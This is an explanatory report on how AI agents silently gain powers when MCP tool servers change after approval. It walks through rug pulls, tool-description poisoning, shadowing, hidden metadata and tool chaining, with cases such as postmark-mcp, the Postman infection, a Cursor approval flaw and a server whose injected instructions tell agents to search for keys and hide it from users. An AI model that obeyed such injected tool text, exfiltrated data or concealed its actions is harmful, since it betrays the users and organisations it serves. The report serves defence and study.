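# How AI agents gain unreviewed powers when tool servers change after deployment

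## How can an AI agent gain new tools after it has been deployed?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often without a person approving each step. A tool is a single operation, such as searching a calendar or deleting a file. Many agents get their tools from tool servers, which are programs that outside companies often write and run. Whoever runs a server can add tools to it at any time, including after someone has checked the server and connected an agent to it. The agent can then do things it could not do at the time of the check, even though nobody has changed the agent.

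The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. When a new revision came out on 28 July 2026, the project's blog reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main development kits, the ready-made code that programmers use to build on the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Suppose a company gives an office agent access to its staff calendars through a calendar server. At approval, the server offers two tools, `search_events` and `delete_all_events`. An administrator reviews both, lets the agent search freely, and sets the software to ask a person before the agent deletes anything. Months later, the server's operator adds a third tool, `share_calendar_publicly`, which opens a calendar to anyone on the internet. Nobody at the company hears about it. Whether the agent can now publish the staff calendars depends largely on the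 software between the server and the model.

### From the server's list to a tool call

That software is the client. It connects to servers and decides which tools the model sees and which it may run. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the whole application, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code, the "host". The host creates one "client" for every server it connects to. In everyday use, "client" covers both. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the specification, makes the host responsible for consent and security policy so that servers stay easy to build. It also lists as a design principle that servers and clients "evolve independently".

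A client reaches a server by a network address or the name of a software package. A user can type in either one or look it up in a registry, a public directory that maps server names to packages or addresses. The client then sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each definition has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema listing the parameters the tool accepts. For `share_calendar_publicly`, the description might be "Make a calendar visible to anyone", and the schema might require one parameter, the calendar's identifier.

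Next the client merges the definitions from all its servers and places them in the model's context, the text the model reads as it works. The model picks a tool by writing out its name and arguments. The client intercepts that output and can then refuse the call, ask a person, or send the server a `tools/call` request. The server carries out the operation and returns a result, which the client adds to the context.

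In this sequence, the agent needs no new code when a tool appears. The model works from the tool's definition alone, so it can use a tool in the afternoon that did not exist that morning. The Model Context Protocol is designed to allow this. Its specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them on its own. The specification also says that a person "should" always be able to deny a call, but "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a client that runs every call without asking can still conform.

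### How a client learns that the list has changed

A server can send a "list changed" notification when its tools change. The notification doesn't identify which tools were added, removed or changed, so the client has to request the list again and compare it with an old copy, if it kept one. The sample code in the Model Context Protocol overview doesn't make this comparison. On each notification, it fetches the new list, replaces the old one and, if a conversation is under way, notifies the model of its new capabilities, all without involving a person. Developers don't have to follow the sample code and can add a check at this step in their own clients.

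The July 2026 revision changed this mechanism. An earlier edition of Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how client and server began with a handshake, and how a server that had declared the feature during the handshake could later send notifications unprompted. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the revision removed both the handshake and sessions, which had let a server link a series of requests. The protocol's core is now stateless, so each request carries everything the server needs to process it.

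Notifications became opt-in as a result. To receive them, a client opens a long-lived stream and specifies which kinds it wants. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) prohibits the server from sending any others. A subscribed client can still miss a notification, particularly when a connection drops, so the overview advises clients to re-request the list as well.

Every tool list now comes with a lifetime in milliseconds. McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, proposed the field partly because many clients and servers had trouble supporting long-lived streams. Notifications also didn't show how stable a list was, so a server whose tools changed once a day looked the same as one whose tools changed every second. In McCaffrey's worked example, the lifetime is five minutes. The client uses its stored copy for that long, then requests the list again the next time it needs it.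 A notification within the five minutes invalidates the stored copy immediately. The lifetime is only an estimate, so the server may change its tools before the lifetime ends.

The revision also removed one way for agents to gain new tools. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a database server that added `query` and `list_tables` to its tool list after the model called `connect_database`. The new rules forbid this, so such a server must now list all three tools from the start, and `query` fails unless the model supplies the identifier that `connect_database` returned. Tool lists can still change for other reasons, such as when the operator deploys a new version, and they can differ between users with different permissions. An administrator who inspects a server under one account may therefore not see the list that an employee's agent receives.

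None of this requires anyone to approve the server's list before it reaches the model. If the calendar server sets a lifetime of five minutes and the client honours it, `share_calendar_publicly` arrives with the first list the client requests after its stored copy expires, whether or not anyone has reviewed the tool. The older mechanism also did not disappear immediately. On release day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support as still rolling out across the company's products.

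### Offered, shown, and run without asking

Saying that an agent "has" a tool can mean that the server offers it, that the client shows it to the model, or that it can run without approval. The server's operator decides which tools to offer. The client can leave some of them out, and the model will not normally call a tool whose definition it has never read. The client's approval settings determine which tools can run without asking.

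The answers can come apart. The calendar server may offer the sharing tool while the client hides it, or the client may show it but stop every call until a person agrees. Trouble starts when a setting covers the server as a whole. An administrator who chooses "always allow" for the calendar server has approved two known tools and, in the same click, whatever its operator adds later. (Agent products differ in what they do with a new tool by default.)

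A client could try to ask a person only about dangerous calls, using the labels that servers attach to their own tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". According to a March post by Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool with no labels counts by default as able to change things and as possibly destructive. These defaults are cautious, but a server can override them by adding a label, which may be false. The specification therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

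The exception matters because a client that trusted the calendar server in spring will presumably still trust the labels on its new tools in autumn. Honest labels would not solve the problem either. Sharing a calendar deletes nothing, so a conscientious programmer could label `share_calendar_publicly` non-destructive, and a client that asks the user only about destructive tools would run it without asking.

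### The credential as a fourth limit

A call that the client permits can still fail if the agent's credential does not cover it. A credential carries scopes, which are named permissions that limit what its holder can do in the service behind a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that a server should refuse a call that lacks the necessary scope and name the scope required. A client acting for a user should then try to obtain a wider credential, which gives the user a new chance to approve or refuse the access.

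How much protection this gives depends on how broad the first grant was. Google's *CalendarScopes* includes one scope to "See, edit, share, and permanently delete" every calendar the user can reach, and a much narrower one for sharing permissions alone. If the office agent's credential has the broad scope, the new sharing tool works the first time the model calls it. Google's setup guide for its own calendar server lists four narrower scopes, for calendar lists, free and busy times, and events. None of them covers sharing, so a new sharing tool on that server should fail until someone grants more access.

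Companies hold scopes that allow more than their current features do. Cronofy, whose software connects to Google calendars, tells customers that it needs the full-access scope to create calendars and that this scope also allows deleting them, although Cronofy has no code that can delete a calendar. There is nothing improper about this, but if such a company later wrote that code, users would have no new permission to approve on Google's consent screen.

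The scope check doesn't cover every server. Authorization is optional in MCP, and local servers take their credentials from the environment they run in instead of going through this process. Adding scopes later can also be difficult, which is a reason to grant too much at the start. A user of the code editor Cursor complained in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that after a request was refused for insufficient scope, the program offered no way to grant the missing scope except by logging out and repeating the whole consent process.

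### Remote servers and local packages

A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client holds only its address. Google's *MCP Reference*, for example, lists the address of the company's calendar server as `calendarmcp.googleapis.com`. A new version can reach every customer at once when the operator deploys it, without any file changing on the customer's side. A customer can stay on an older version only if the operator keeps it running.

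A local server is a package that the client starts on the user's computer. Its code stays the same until someone reinstalls it or the launch command fetches a newer release. For example, a teaching page from VIPS gives the command `uvx mcp-server-google-calendar` to start a calendar server, where `uvx` is a launcher that downloads and runs a Python package. The command doesn't specify a version, so the launcher runs whichever release it finds or has already stored. Other configurations specify "latest". In either case, restarting the server can add new tools, and the user may not know that it was updated.

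### Why honest servers change their lists

The simplest reason for a server to add tools is to support new features. A calendar company that builds public sharing, for example, will want agents to be able to use it. Tool definitions also take up room in the model's context, and a server with forty tools can add all forty definitions to every conversation. A request on Cursor's forum, *MCP*, and the replies to it describe servers that deliberately keep the list short. One design offers a single discovery tool at first and the rest on demand. Another shows only a login tool until the user has logged in, and a third picks tools to suit the user's open project.

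A changing tool list can even be a safety measure. In *tools/listChanged Is a Bug, Not a Feature*, the developer of Dictator, a server that checks text, explains that the server starts with one setup tool and adds three working tools once a configuration file exists. One advantage the developer lists is that destructive tools appear only after the server confirms that the files are in a version-controlled folder.

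Such designs fail if the client ignores the notification, which is what the developer complained about. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did nothing when Dictator announced new tools, and they appeared only after a manual reconnection. According to an update from February 2026, version 2.1.0 fixed this. The developer also proposed a fix for OpenAI's agent, Codex, but OpenAI closed it because the company accepts outside code by invitation only. The Cursor thread contains the same complaint about Cursor and also names Claude Code, so the reports on Claude Code conflict. One participant in the thread calls the behaviour a breach of the protocol, but concedes that the text only implies, and does not expressly require, that the client request a new list after a notification.

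A client that ignores the notification unintentionally keeps the agent's tools unchanged until the next restart or reconnection. It then loads the full new list, and nobody reviews it. The 2026 revision weakens part of the developers' case because it forbids tools that appear as a result of the model calling another tool. Dictator's staged list therefore seems to need a redesign. Tools can still appear after login if the login changes the credential sent with each request.

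### Silent permission expansion

Permission drift is growth over time in what a program may do, without a fresh decision to allow it. Silent permission expansion is the form that affects agents, in which a change on the tool server's side adds to what an agent can do and no one responsible for the agent reviews it. In the calendar example, this happens only if the operator adds `share_calendar_publicly`, the client passes the new definition to the model and runs the call without asking for approval, and the credential is broad enough to allow sharing. Even if the operator announced the tool in its release notes, the expansion is still silent if no one responsible for the agent read them.

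An agent can also gain powers when an update expands what one of its existing tools can do. Some updates are malicious. In a rug pull, a server's operator gets harmless tools approved and then changes them into harmful ones. The client receives the malicious definition through the same `tools/list` request as an honest one, and the protocol gives it no way to tell the two apart.

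## In what ways can a server update widen what an agent can do?

A new tool is the easiest change to catch because its name appears in the server's tool list. Operators can also widen what an agent can do in ways that are harder to notice, some of which leave the list unchanged. Comparing these changes requires a way to describe what an agent can do.

### Offered, enabled and authorised

The limits set by the server, the client and the credential combine into a simple model. Let O be the set of operations that the server offers, E the set that the client enables (shows to the model and runs without asking anyone), and A the set that the credential authorises. The agent's effective power P is what the three have in common:

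P = O ∩ E ∩ A

When an update adds operations to O, the agent gains only those that E and A already contain. Likewise, a looser client setting or a wider credential gives the agent only those added operations that the other two sets already contain.

The table applies this to the office agent and its calendar server. The power in question is publishing a staff calendar without anyone's approval.

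| Situation | Offered | Enabled | Authorised | Can the agent publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of approval, with "always allow" for the whole server and a broad credential | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The operator adds `share_calendar_publicly` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same update, but the client enables only the two tools the administrator named | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same update, but the credential covers events only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
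| Months later, someone widens that credential for another purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who reviews updates as they arrive can miss the case in the last row. The sharing tool could do nothing when it was added, so a reviewer might reasonably have ignored it, and it starts working later without another server update.

The three sets have to contain operations with their arguments, such as "search my own calendar" and "search a colleague's calendar", because tool names are too coarse to distinguish the two. But client settings often use only tool names, which lets several kinds of change through.

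### Changes to the published definition

A client that keeps the old list can detect a new tool by comparing names, but to detect a new parameter on an old tool, it must compare parameters too. Suppose the operator gives `search_events` an optional `owner` parameter that accepts any colleague's address. The tool's name is the same and the administrator's permission to search freely still applies, but the agent can now read the director's diary if the credential allows it. An operator can also widen the agent's access by loosening an existing parameter. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull* (2026), a reference page from a company that sells a filter for tool calls, gives the example of a file path parameter that is changed to accept any location on the disk.

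Either change shows up if the client compares full input schemas, but the July 2026 revision of the protocol makes it tempting to check only the tool's name. Every request over the web must now carry that name in a header, so that gateways can authorise calls without reading the request body, according to Model Context Protocol's release announcement. A gateway that checks only the name will allow a call to a familiar tool even if the call contains a new argument. Schemas may also become harder to read, because they can now use any keyword of the current JSON Schema standard, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026). A reviewer may therefore have to work out what a changed schema accepts instead of spotting an extra line.

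A rewritten description can change what the agent does with powers it already has, without adding anything to the three sets. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, point out that the description is free text which the protocol does not validate, and that the notes on individual parameters inside the schema are also free text. The model reads all of it. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) criticize existing deployments for treating this text as trusted metadata even though it goes straight into the model's reasoning.

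Even an honest edit to a tool's description can cause trouble. If the calendar operator redescribes `delete_all_events` as a way to "clear a calendar before importing a new one", the model may well choose it during a routine import. The office agent's client would still ask a person first, but a client set to "always allow" would run the tool without asking.

The security company Invariant Labs tested the hostile version on the code editor Cursor. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reports that instructions hidden in the description of a tool for adding two numbers made the agent send private files to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window left out the part of the input that held the stolen data. In a second experiment, the company connected a trusted email server alongside the malicious one. The malicious description changed how the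 agent used the email tool, and messages went to the attacker whatever recipient the user had named. In this attack, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing, the attacker's own tool never has to run, so a reviewer who checks only what the altered server can do will miss it.

The client receives each description in full and can compare old and new text character by character, but a person looking at an approval window may see much less. *MCP Rug Pull Attack* (2026), an article by Waxell, which sells a gateway for tool servers, describes a July 2026 preprint by Mohammadreza Rashidi that tested eight ways of hiding text in tool metadata. All eight delivered the text to the model, one was invisible in the approval window, and none made the protocol require a new approval.

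### Changes that leave the definition alone

An operator can also change a server's code without changing its published definition. `search_events` might start sending a copy of every query to an analytics company. With a remote server, the client can compare only the results, which may look normal. With a local package, someone can detect the change by checking the version number or the files.

An update can also widen what an agent can do by removing a safeguard. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol lets a server interrupt a call to ask the user for confirmation. In the protocol's announcement, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, says the company plans to use this for queries that would delete data. The confirmation is part of the server's code, so a later version can drop it without changing the tool's definition.

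The three-part model also doesn't fully describe local servers, because their code runs with whatever rights the process has on the user's machine. The client's settings govern tool calls, but the program can do other things between calls without a request from the language model.

A client can detect some moves of a server to another network host, but not all. If someone edits the address in the client's configuration, the client can compare it with the one a person approved. If the operator keeps the address and passes requests on to another company's machines, nothing in the protocol alerts the client. Each result is supposed to identify the server, but the operator chooses that name. The Model Context Protocol changelog now requires clients to store each client credential under the authorization server that issued it, use it with no other, and register again if the authorization server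 changes. Credentials can therefore expose a move that changes the authorization server, because it interrupts the connection, but moving only the tool server may not interrupt it.

What an agent is authorised to do can also grow. When a tool needs a wider client credential, the client at least takes part and the user can refuse. The November 2025 revision introduced this arrangement, according to *Supported Protocol Version*, one software library's documentation page.

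Growth in what the server itself can reach is harder to notice. Many servers use their own credentials to reach the data they serve. If the calendar operator links its server to the company's absence records, `search_events` may begin to return sick leave even though neither the client's credential nor the tool's definition has changed. *MCP-38* lists excessive permissions as a separate threat because tools ask for broader access than they need. An unused permission of this kind does no harm until an update adds an operation that uses it.

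### Instructions that arrive beside the tools

A server can also give a model text other than tool definitions. The protocol lets servers publish reusable templates called "prompts". In November 2026, *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks* (Smith, 2026) reported that new Anthropic capabilities also let builders deliver instructions along with their integrations. Developers often call such a package a skill, meaning written guidance, sometimes with files, on how an agent should carry out a kind of task.

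The calendar server's instructions might tell the agent to share the calendar when a meeting includes outside guests, so that the guests can find a time. Some customers would want this, but it would also make `share_calendar_publicly` a routine step instead of a tool the agent uses on request. A client that compares only tool definitions would not detect the change. The client does receive the instructions, so it can store and compare them too, but it has to treat them as part of what someone approved.

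### Harmless tools in combination

Some dangers come from a sequence of operations, but the model P = O ∩ E ∩ A treats each operation separately, as this discussion has so far. The programmer Simon Willison warned early on about combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, observes that tools using this protocol can easily create that combination.

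The calendar agent already has two of the ingredients, since it reads staff diaries and those diaries contain invitations written by strangers. Suppose the operator now adds `preview_link`, which loads a web page mentioned in an event so that the agent can summarise it. The tool only reads, so a reviewer who looked at it alone would probably approve it. But a web request can send information to whoever runs the site, so a malicious invitation could now lead the agent to leak other people's appointments.

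Shen and colleagues call this parasitic tool chaining. The client can easily detect the new tool, but no single tool's definition shows that the combination is dangerous. Adding a tool to forty others creates forty new pairs to review, plus any longer chains. Some of the existing tools may belong to other companies' servers, and the calendar operator does not know which servers its customers have connected, so even a careful operator cannot do this part of the review.

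### Ordinary growth, carelessness and attack

The same technical change can have different causes. The right response depends on the cause, which the client cannot determine from the tool's definition. Most changes that widen an agent's powers are ordinary, such as a tool for a feature that customers asked for, and the company has to decide whether it wants the feature. A careless change is one that the operator did not intend or did not check, such as a parameter that accepts more than its author realised, and the operator needs to correct it. In a hostile change, somebody means to use the agent against its owner, so the company has to remove the server and replace any credentials the server could have reached.

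An attack can also exploit carelessness, as one did at Postman, a company that makes software for testing web services. According to the company's own account, Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*, an automated build ran on 23 November 2025 in a repository that lacked a proper lockfile, the file that fixes which version of each dependency a build installs. The build picked up packages that a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud had already infected. The program found a publishing token there and used it to release three infected versions of each of 17 Postman packages within fifteen minutes.

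One of the 17 was a tool server. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, lists versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of Postman's official MCP server package and reports that the infected code stole credentials and could destroy the user's home directory. Postman says the packages were available for about six hours, but its own timeline runs from 9 p.m. to just before 8 a.m. the next day, when the last of them was removed. Nobody at Postman meant any harm, so even thorough vetting of the company would not have made a customer safer.

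### The rug pull and its history

The term "rug pull" dates from April 2025. Invariant Labs used it in its 1 April notification for a server that changes a tool's description after the client has approved it. On 9 April, Willison credited an essay Elena Cross had published a few days earlier. In her example, a tool that looks safe on day one is sending the user's keys to an attacker by day seven.

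Willison also describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a server offers a harmless tool that returns a fact of the day. The server later swaps the tool's definition for one that induces the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to a stranger, through a separate WhatsApp server that the user had connected and trusted. Nobody tampers with the WhatsApp server. Willison notes that some clients displayed tool descriptions at the start but did not tell users when the descriptions changed.

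Researchers soon added the attack to their formal classifications. PolicyLayer cites a June 2025 paper in which Bhatt, Narajala and Habler treat it as one of the protocol's primary threats, and Jamshidi and colleagues define it alongside tool poisoning and shadowing. PolicyLayer distinguishes two forms. The server can change the published definition, or it can keep the definition and change the tool's behaviour, perhaps after a set number of calls. A client can detect the first form by comparing the text of the definitions, but not the second.

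### What the disclosures report

The best-known case is postmark-mcp, a package that posed as the tool server of Postmark, an email delivery service. The security company Koi, which found the attack, reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. Postmark confirmed the sequence and said it had no part in the package. The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious release to 17 September 2025, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), published on 26 September, also identifies 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

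In the terms used above, the agent's power to send email was already offered, enabled and authorised. The new code used that power while the tool appeared unchanged, so the agent could not detect it.

The reach of the attack is much less certain than its mechanism. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, with between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day in total. Koi calls this a guess, and it counts each active download as a separate organisation. Waxell's article repeats a version from the magazine CSO Online that gives 500 organisations and applies the same range of emails to each one, which makes the total 500 times larger. Koi's arithmetic supports only the smaller total.

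Koi also portrays the package as one developers had come to rely on. But according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded it on 15 September, two days before the hostile version. The fifteen clean releases therefore seem to have come out within two days, and many users probably installed the hostile version first.

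Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found a flaw in how the client Cursor recorded users' approvals. Cursor tied approval of a tool server to the server's name in a configuration file. Anyone who could edit that file in a shared project could keep the name and replace the command that started the server. Cursor then ran the new command on a colleague's machine, without a prompt, each time the colleague opened the project. This is a change to the client's configuration rather than an update by the server's operator, but it defeats approval in the same way.

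The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025. Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July, and in Check Point's tests any edit to the configuration, even an added space, now brings up a new prompt. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* lists the affected versions as 1.2.4 and earlier, and cites a report that Cursor had more than a million users in January 2025, all of whom might have been exposed. Tenable says nobody exploited the flaw before the fix, but the reason it gives is that the researchers told Cursor privately, which doesn't show that nobody else had found it.

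A server update can widen what an agent does by rewriting a tool's description. Microsoft (2026) sets out such a scenario in its disclosure of 30 June. A finance team connects an agent to an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details, and the team's service owner approves the server without a separate security review. An update then changes the tool's description but not its name or visible summary. When an analyst next asks a routine question about a supplier, the analyst sees an ordinary answer, but the agent also gathers the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the server.

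Each step was within the agent's existing permissions. The invoice query ran with the analyst's own rights, and the company had already approved the server that received the invoices. According to Microsoft, the new description takes effect without review only where changing a description does not trigger a new approval.

### Have attackers done this in production?

PolicyLayer wrote on 19 April 2026 that it had found no publicly disclosed, named victim of a rug pull in production, but Waxell claims to describe "five real production incidents" in its article. Both companies sell protection against the attack, so neither has an obvious reason to understate it. The original reports do not fully support either company's claim.

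Only one of Waxell's five examples, postmark-mcp, is a hostile update to a server that people were using. Researchers discovered the Cursor flaw, and there was no reported victim. A cloned server for the Oura ring, a health tracker, was malicious from its first version, as Waxell itself says. The open-source agent Clawdbot leaked data because its default settings left it open to the internet, and nobody had changed a tool. In the last example, a demonstration by Invariant Labs, GitHub's official server worked as designed, and the agent read malicious instructions in a public post.

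PolicyLayer classifies postmark-mcp as a package that was compromised on first install rather than as a rug pull. That may be accurate for many of its users, given the two-day gap, but it conflicts with the release history that Koi, Postmark and OSV all give. It also conflicts with PolicyLayer's own definition of a rug pull, which includes a change of behaviour behind an unchanged tool definition. Hostile updates to tool servers have therefore reached the public, in postmark-mcp and again in Postman's official package two months later.

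The closest to a named victim is NowSecure (2025), a mobile security company that told customers one tainted Postman package had run in an internal build system and exposed credentials there. It found no access to customer data. The company did not say in its notice which of the 17 packages was responsible, so that package may or may not have been the tool server.

No public report names an organisation harmed by the narrower attack, in which a server rewrites its definitions after approval. Microsoft says it observed the technique in 2026 against a growing range of company agents, but it withholds the names of those affected and gives no count. The finance scenario illustrates the pattern rather than documenting a particular breach.

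A live example came to light after PolicyLayer's search. In *Deadbugz*, Fogel (2026) reports that the company Pillar Security found a public server offering two text-editing tools that behaved normally for the first three calls. After that, the tool definitions and the prompts the server returned contained instructions to look for passwords and keys and to hide the search from the user. A tester who made one or two calls would have found nothing wrong. On 10 August 2026, a single account proposed adding the server, or something related to it, to 23 software projects in 74 minutes. When Pillar checked, maintainers had closed 19 of the proposals and merged none.

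## How often do tool servers change, and how much of that change adds power?

Few hostile updates are known, but ordinary updates are common. In the public registry, between a fifth and a quarter of servers have changed their listing at some point, and a small minority of servers make most of the changes. Servers that release new versions tend to add tools. Nobody has measured how often an update gives a deployed agent a new power. Measuring this would require combining the server's tool list, the client's settings and the credential, but the largest studies use only each server's short public listing.

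### What a registry listing leaves out

The official MCP registry holds one record for each published version of a server. The record gives the server's name, a description of at most 100 characters, the packages that contain its code and any network addresses where it runs. The record has no field for tool definitions, so it does not show which tools an agent would receive.

A study of registry records can miss new powers and count changes that add none. Suppose the operator of the office calendar server adds a tool called `share_calendar_publicly`. The server's new registry record may differ from the old one only in its version number. If the operator instead rewrites the description "Manage your calendar" as "Manage your calendar with ease", the record changes but the agent can do nothing new.

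### Comparing one published version with the next

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the whole registry in August 2026. It held 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers, the oldest from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and network addresses with those of the next. At least one of the three had changed on 4,547 of these servers (51.1%).

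Kraishan calls a change silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while the meaning or the destination changes. Any rewording of the description counts, even a corrected spelling mistake. By this definition, 40.6% of the 8,900 servers had changed silently. Descriptions had changed on 3,242 servers, about nine in ten of those with a silent change. Most of the changes Kraishan counts as silent are therefore not silent permission expansion.

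A move to another host is more worrying. Kraishan found 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their registry name but moved to an address on a different host. A client that looks the name up again would send the agent's calls to machines nobody had checked, while a client that stored the old address would keep calling the old host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but the registry offers no way to tell a migration from a takeover.

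The comparison also misses changes outside the three fields. The other 4,353 servers published several versions without changing any of those fields, but those versions presumably contained new code, and some may have contained new tools.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day, but that holds only for someone who installs a server on the day it first appears. A simpler explanation for these quick changes is that publishers post a listing, notice a mistake and correct it.

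Silent changes were also associated with security problems. Kraishan ran a pattern-matching scanner over the servers' source code. Servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding, compared with other servers that had several versions. For example, if 9% of the other servers had such a finding, about 23% of the servers with a silent change would have one.

This is only a correlation, so it does not show that the changes made the servers less safe. Kraishan suggests that careless development may cause both the changes and the findings. Code size could also explain the link, because the comparison does not adjust for it and Kraishan's own regression shows higher odds of a finding in servers with more source files. The scanner is also imprecise. In a hand-checked sample of 294 findings, 56% were real. A server that keeps changing its listing may still deserve a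 closer look.

### Following the registry for 89 days

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry through 120 snapshots between 30 April and 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966 in those 88.6 days. For every server in every snapshot, Bharti computed one hash of the whole record and another of the description alone. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes.

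Within 30 days, 11.9% of records changed. The rate was fairly steady across three separate 30-day periods, at 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. Descriptions changed much less often, at 3.3% in 30 days. Over 89 days, about 19% of records changed, but that estimate is based on the small group of servers listed at the start.

A small share of servers accounted for most of the changes. Of 18,748 servers that Bharti could follow across at least ten intervals between snapshots, 14,096 (75.2%) never changed. Another 2,183 changed once, and 350 changed ten times or more. The busiest 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all the changes.

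This unevenness defeats an obvious way of estimating how fast a review goes out of date. On a typical day, 1.465% of records changed. If each server had that chance of changing every day, the share that changed within 30 days would be:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%

The measured share was a third of that. The formula overestimates because it assumes each day's changes fall on servers at random, so most hit a server that had not changed before. If one of 100 servers released a new version every day and the rest never changed, the daily rate would be 1%, and the formula would predict that 26 servers had changed after 30 days, when only one had. Bharti's data show a milder form of this pattern, with 15,805 changes coming from 4,652 servers. By day 89, the formula predicts 73%.

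An average is therefore a poor guide to the particular servers a company uses, and a server's age is a better one. Among 5,594 servers that Bharti could follow from their first week to their tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days to 6.9. Someone who approves a server in its first week should expect more changes than someone who approves an older one.

The registry data contain one hint that servers add tools more often than they remove them. The descriptions of 861 servers include a tool count. During the study, the stated count rose 248 times and fell 17 times, for a net gain of 2,435 tools. One server's count rose from 8 to 27 in a day. However, most changes were small, and publishers who treat the count as a selling point may update it sooner after adding tools than after removing them.

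### Can past changes show which servers to check again?

A company with limited time might recheck only the servers that have changed most in the past. Bharti tested this on descriptions in two tests, ranking servers by their changes over the first 44 or 60 days and using the remaining days to see which ones changed. Among servers already seen in the ranking period, checking the top 5% caught 19.3% of those whose description later changed in one test and 21.5% in the other.

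That is about four times better than picking servers at random, and past changes do help predict later ones. Of the servers whose description changed in the first half of the study, 13.8% changed it again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the rest. But few servers have a history to rank. After 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their description, about as many as the 609 checks that a 5% budget allows. Beyond those 613, the history gives no basis for choosing which server to check next.

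About four in five of the known servers whose description changed had therefore never changed it before. The ranking also can't include servers that arrive later, which made up roughly half of all servers with a changed description. When those are counted, the top 5% of the ranking included only about a tenth of the servers whose description changed.

Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description and rechecking a server whenever its hash changes, along with regular sweeps of the whole registry. In the last 30 days of the study, this would have meant about 39 rechecks a day across the registry. Bharti runs a commercial scanning service and so has an interest in the recommendation, but anyone can test it on the data released with the paper. The recommendation covers only registry descriptions, though a client could use the same method on tool definitions.

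### Half of all servers, or a quarter?

Kraishan's 51% and Bharti's finding that three quarters of servers never changed look incompatible. Most of the gap comes from the choice of denominator.

| Study and group of servers | Period | Servers in the group | Changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan, servers with several versions | September 2025 to August 2026 | 8,900 | 4,547 | 51% |
| Kraishan, whole registry | September 2025 to August 2026 | 21,643 | 4,547 | 21% |
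| Bharti, servers followed across at least ten intervals | 30 April to 28 July 2026 | 18,748 | 4,652 | 25% |

Kraishan's percentage leaves out 12,743 servers that had published only one version, since there was nothing to compare. If they count as unchanged, the share drops to 21%. Single-version servers were also common in an independent count of 20,359 registered servers. *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You* (Lane, 2026) found that 59.5% of them had published only once.

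The two figures are close partly by luck. Kraishan's data cover three fields over about eleven months, whereas Bharti's cover the whole record over three months. Kraishan's longer period should raise the share of changed servers, and the narrower set of fields should lower it. Both studies use the same registry, so their agreement isn't evidence about servers that companies list elsewhere or keep private.

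The 21% and 25% figures estimate how much of the registry changes. Half of the servers that kept releasing versions had changed their listing, and that figure is more relevant to a company that connects to a maintained server. None of these figures measures how likely such a server is to have added a tool.

### Counting tools in released packages

Researchers can get closer to that by installing old versions of a server and listing the tools each one offers. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 515 servers with 9,273 published versions and 6,436 distinct tools. Between the servers' first and latest releases, the average number of tools rose, as did the number of parameters and the length of the descriptions.

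By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and dropped 22.1%, or 54.6% altogether. An administrator's review of every tool in the first release would therefore be out of date for more than half of them. The study compares first and latest versions whether they are weeks or years apart, so these figures don't give a rate of change. They also don't measure added power, because dropping a tool removes power and a modified tool may have only a reworded description.

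Additions were still common. Liu and colleagues sorted changes to published packages and to servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, into 18 kinds. The same six kinds were the most frequent in both groups. One was adding a tool, and two others involved adding an optional parameter to an existing tool. New tools and reworded tool descriptions dominated in the packages, while parameter changes were relatively more common on the hosted servers.

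*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) comes closest to counting new powers. It sampled up to 20 releases each of the official reference servers and the 15 most downloaded suitable servers from other publishers, covering January 2025 to September 2026. Of the sampled releases, 604 returned their tool list when requested, giving 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 packages.

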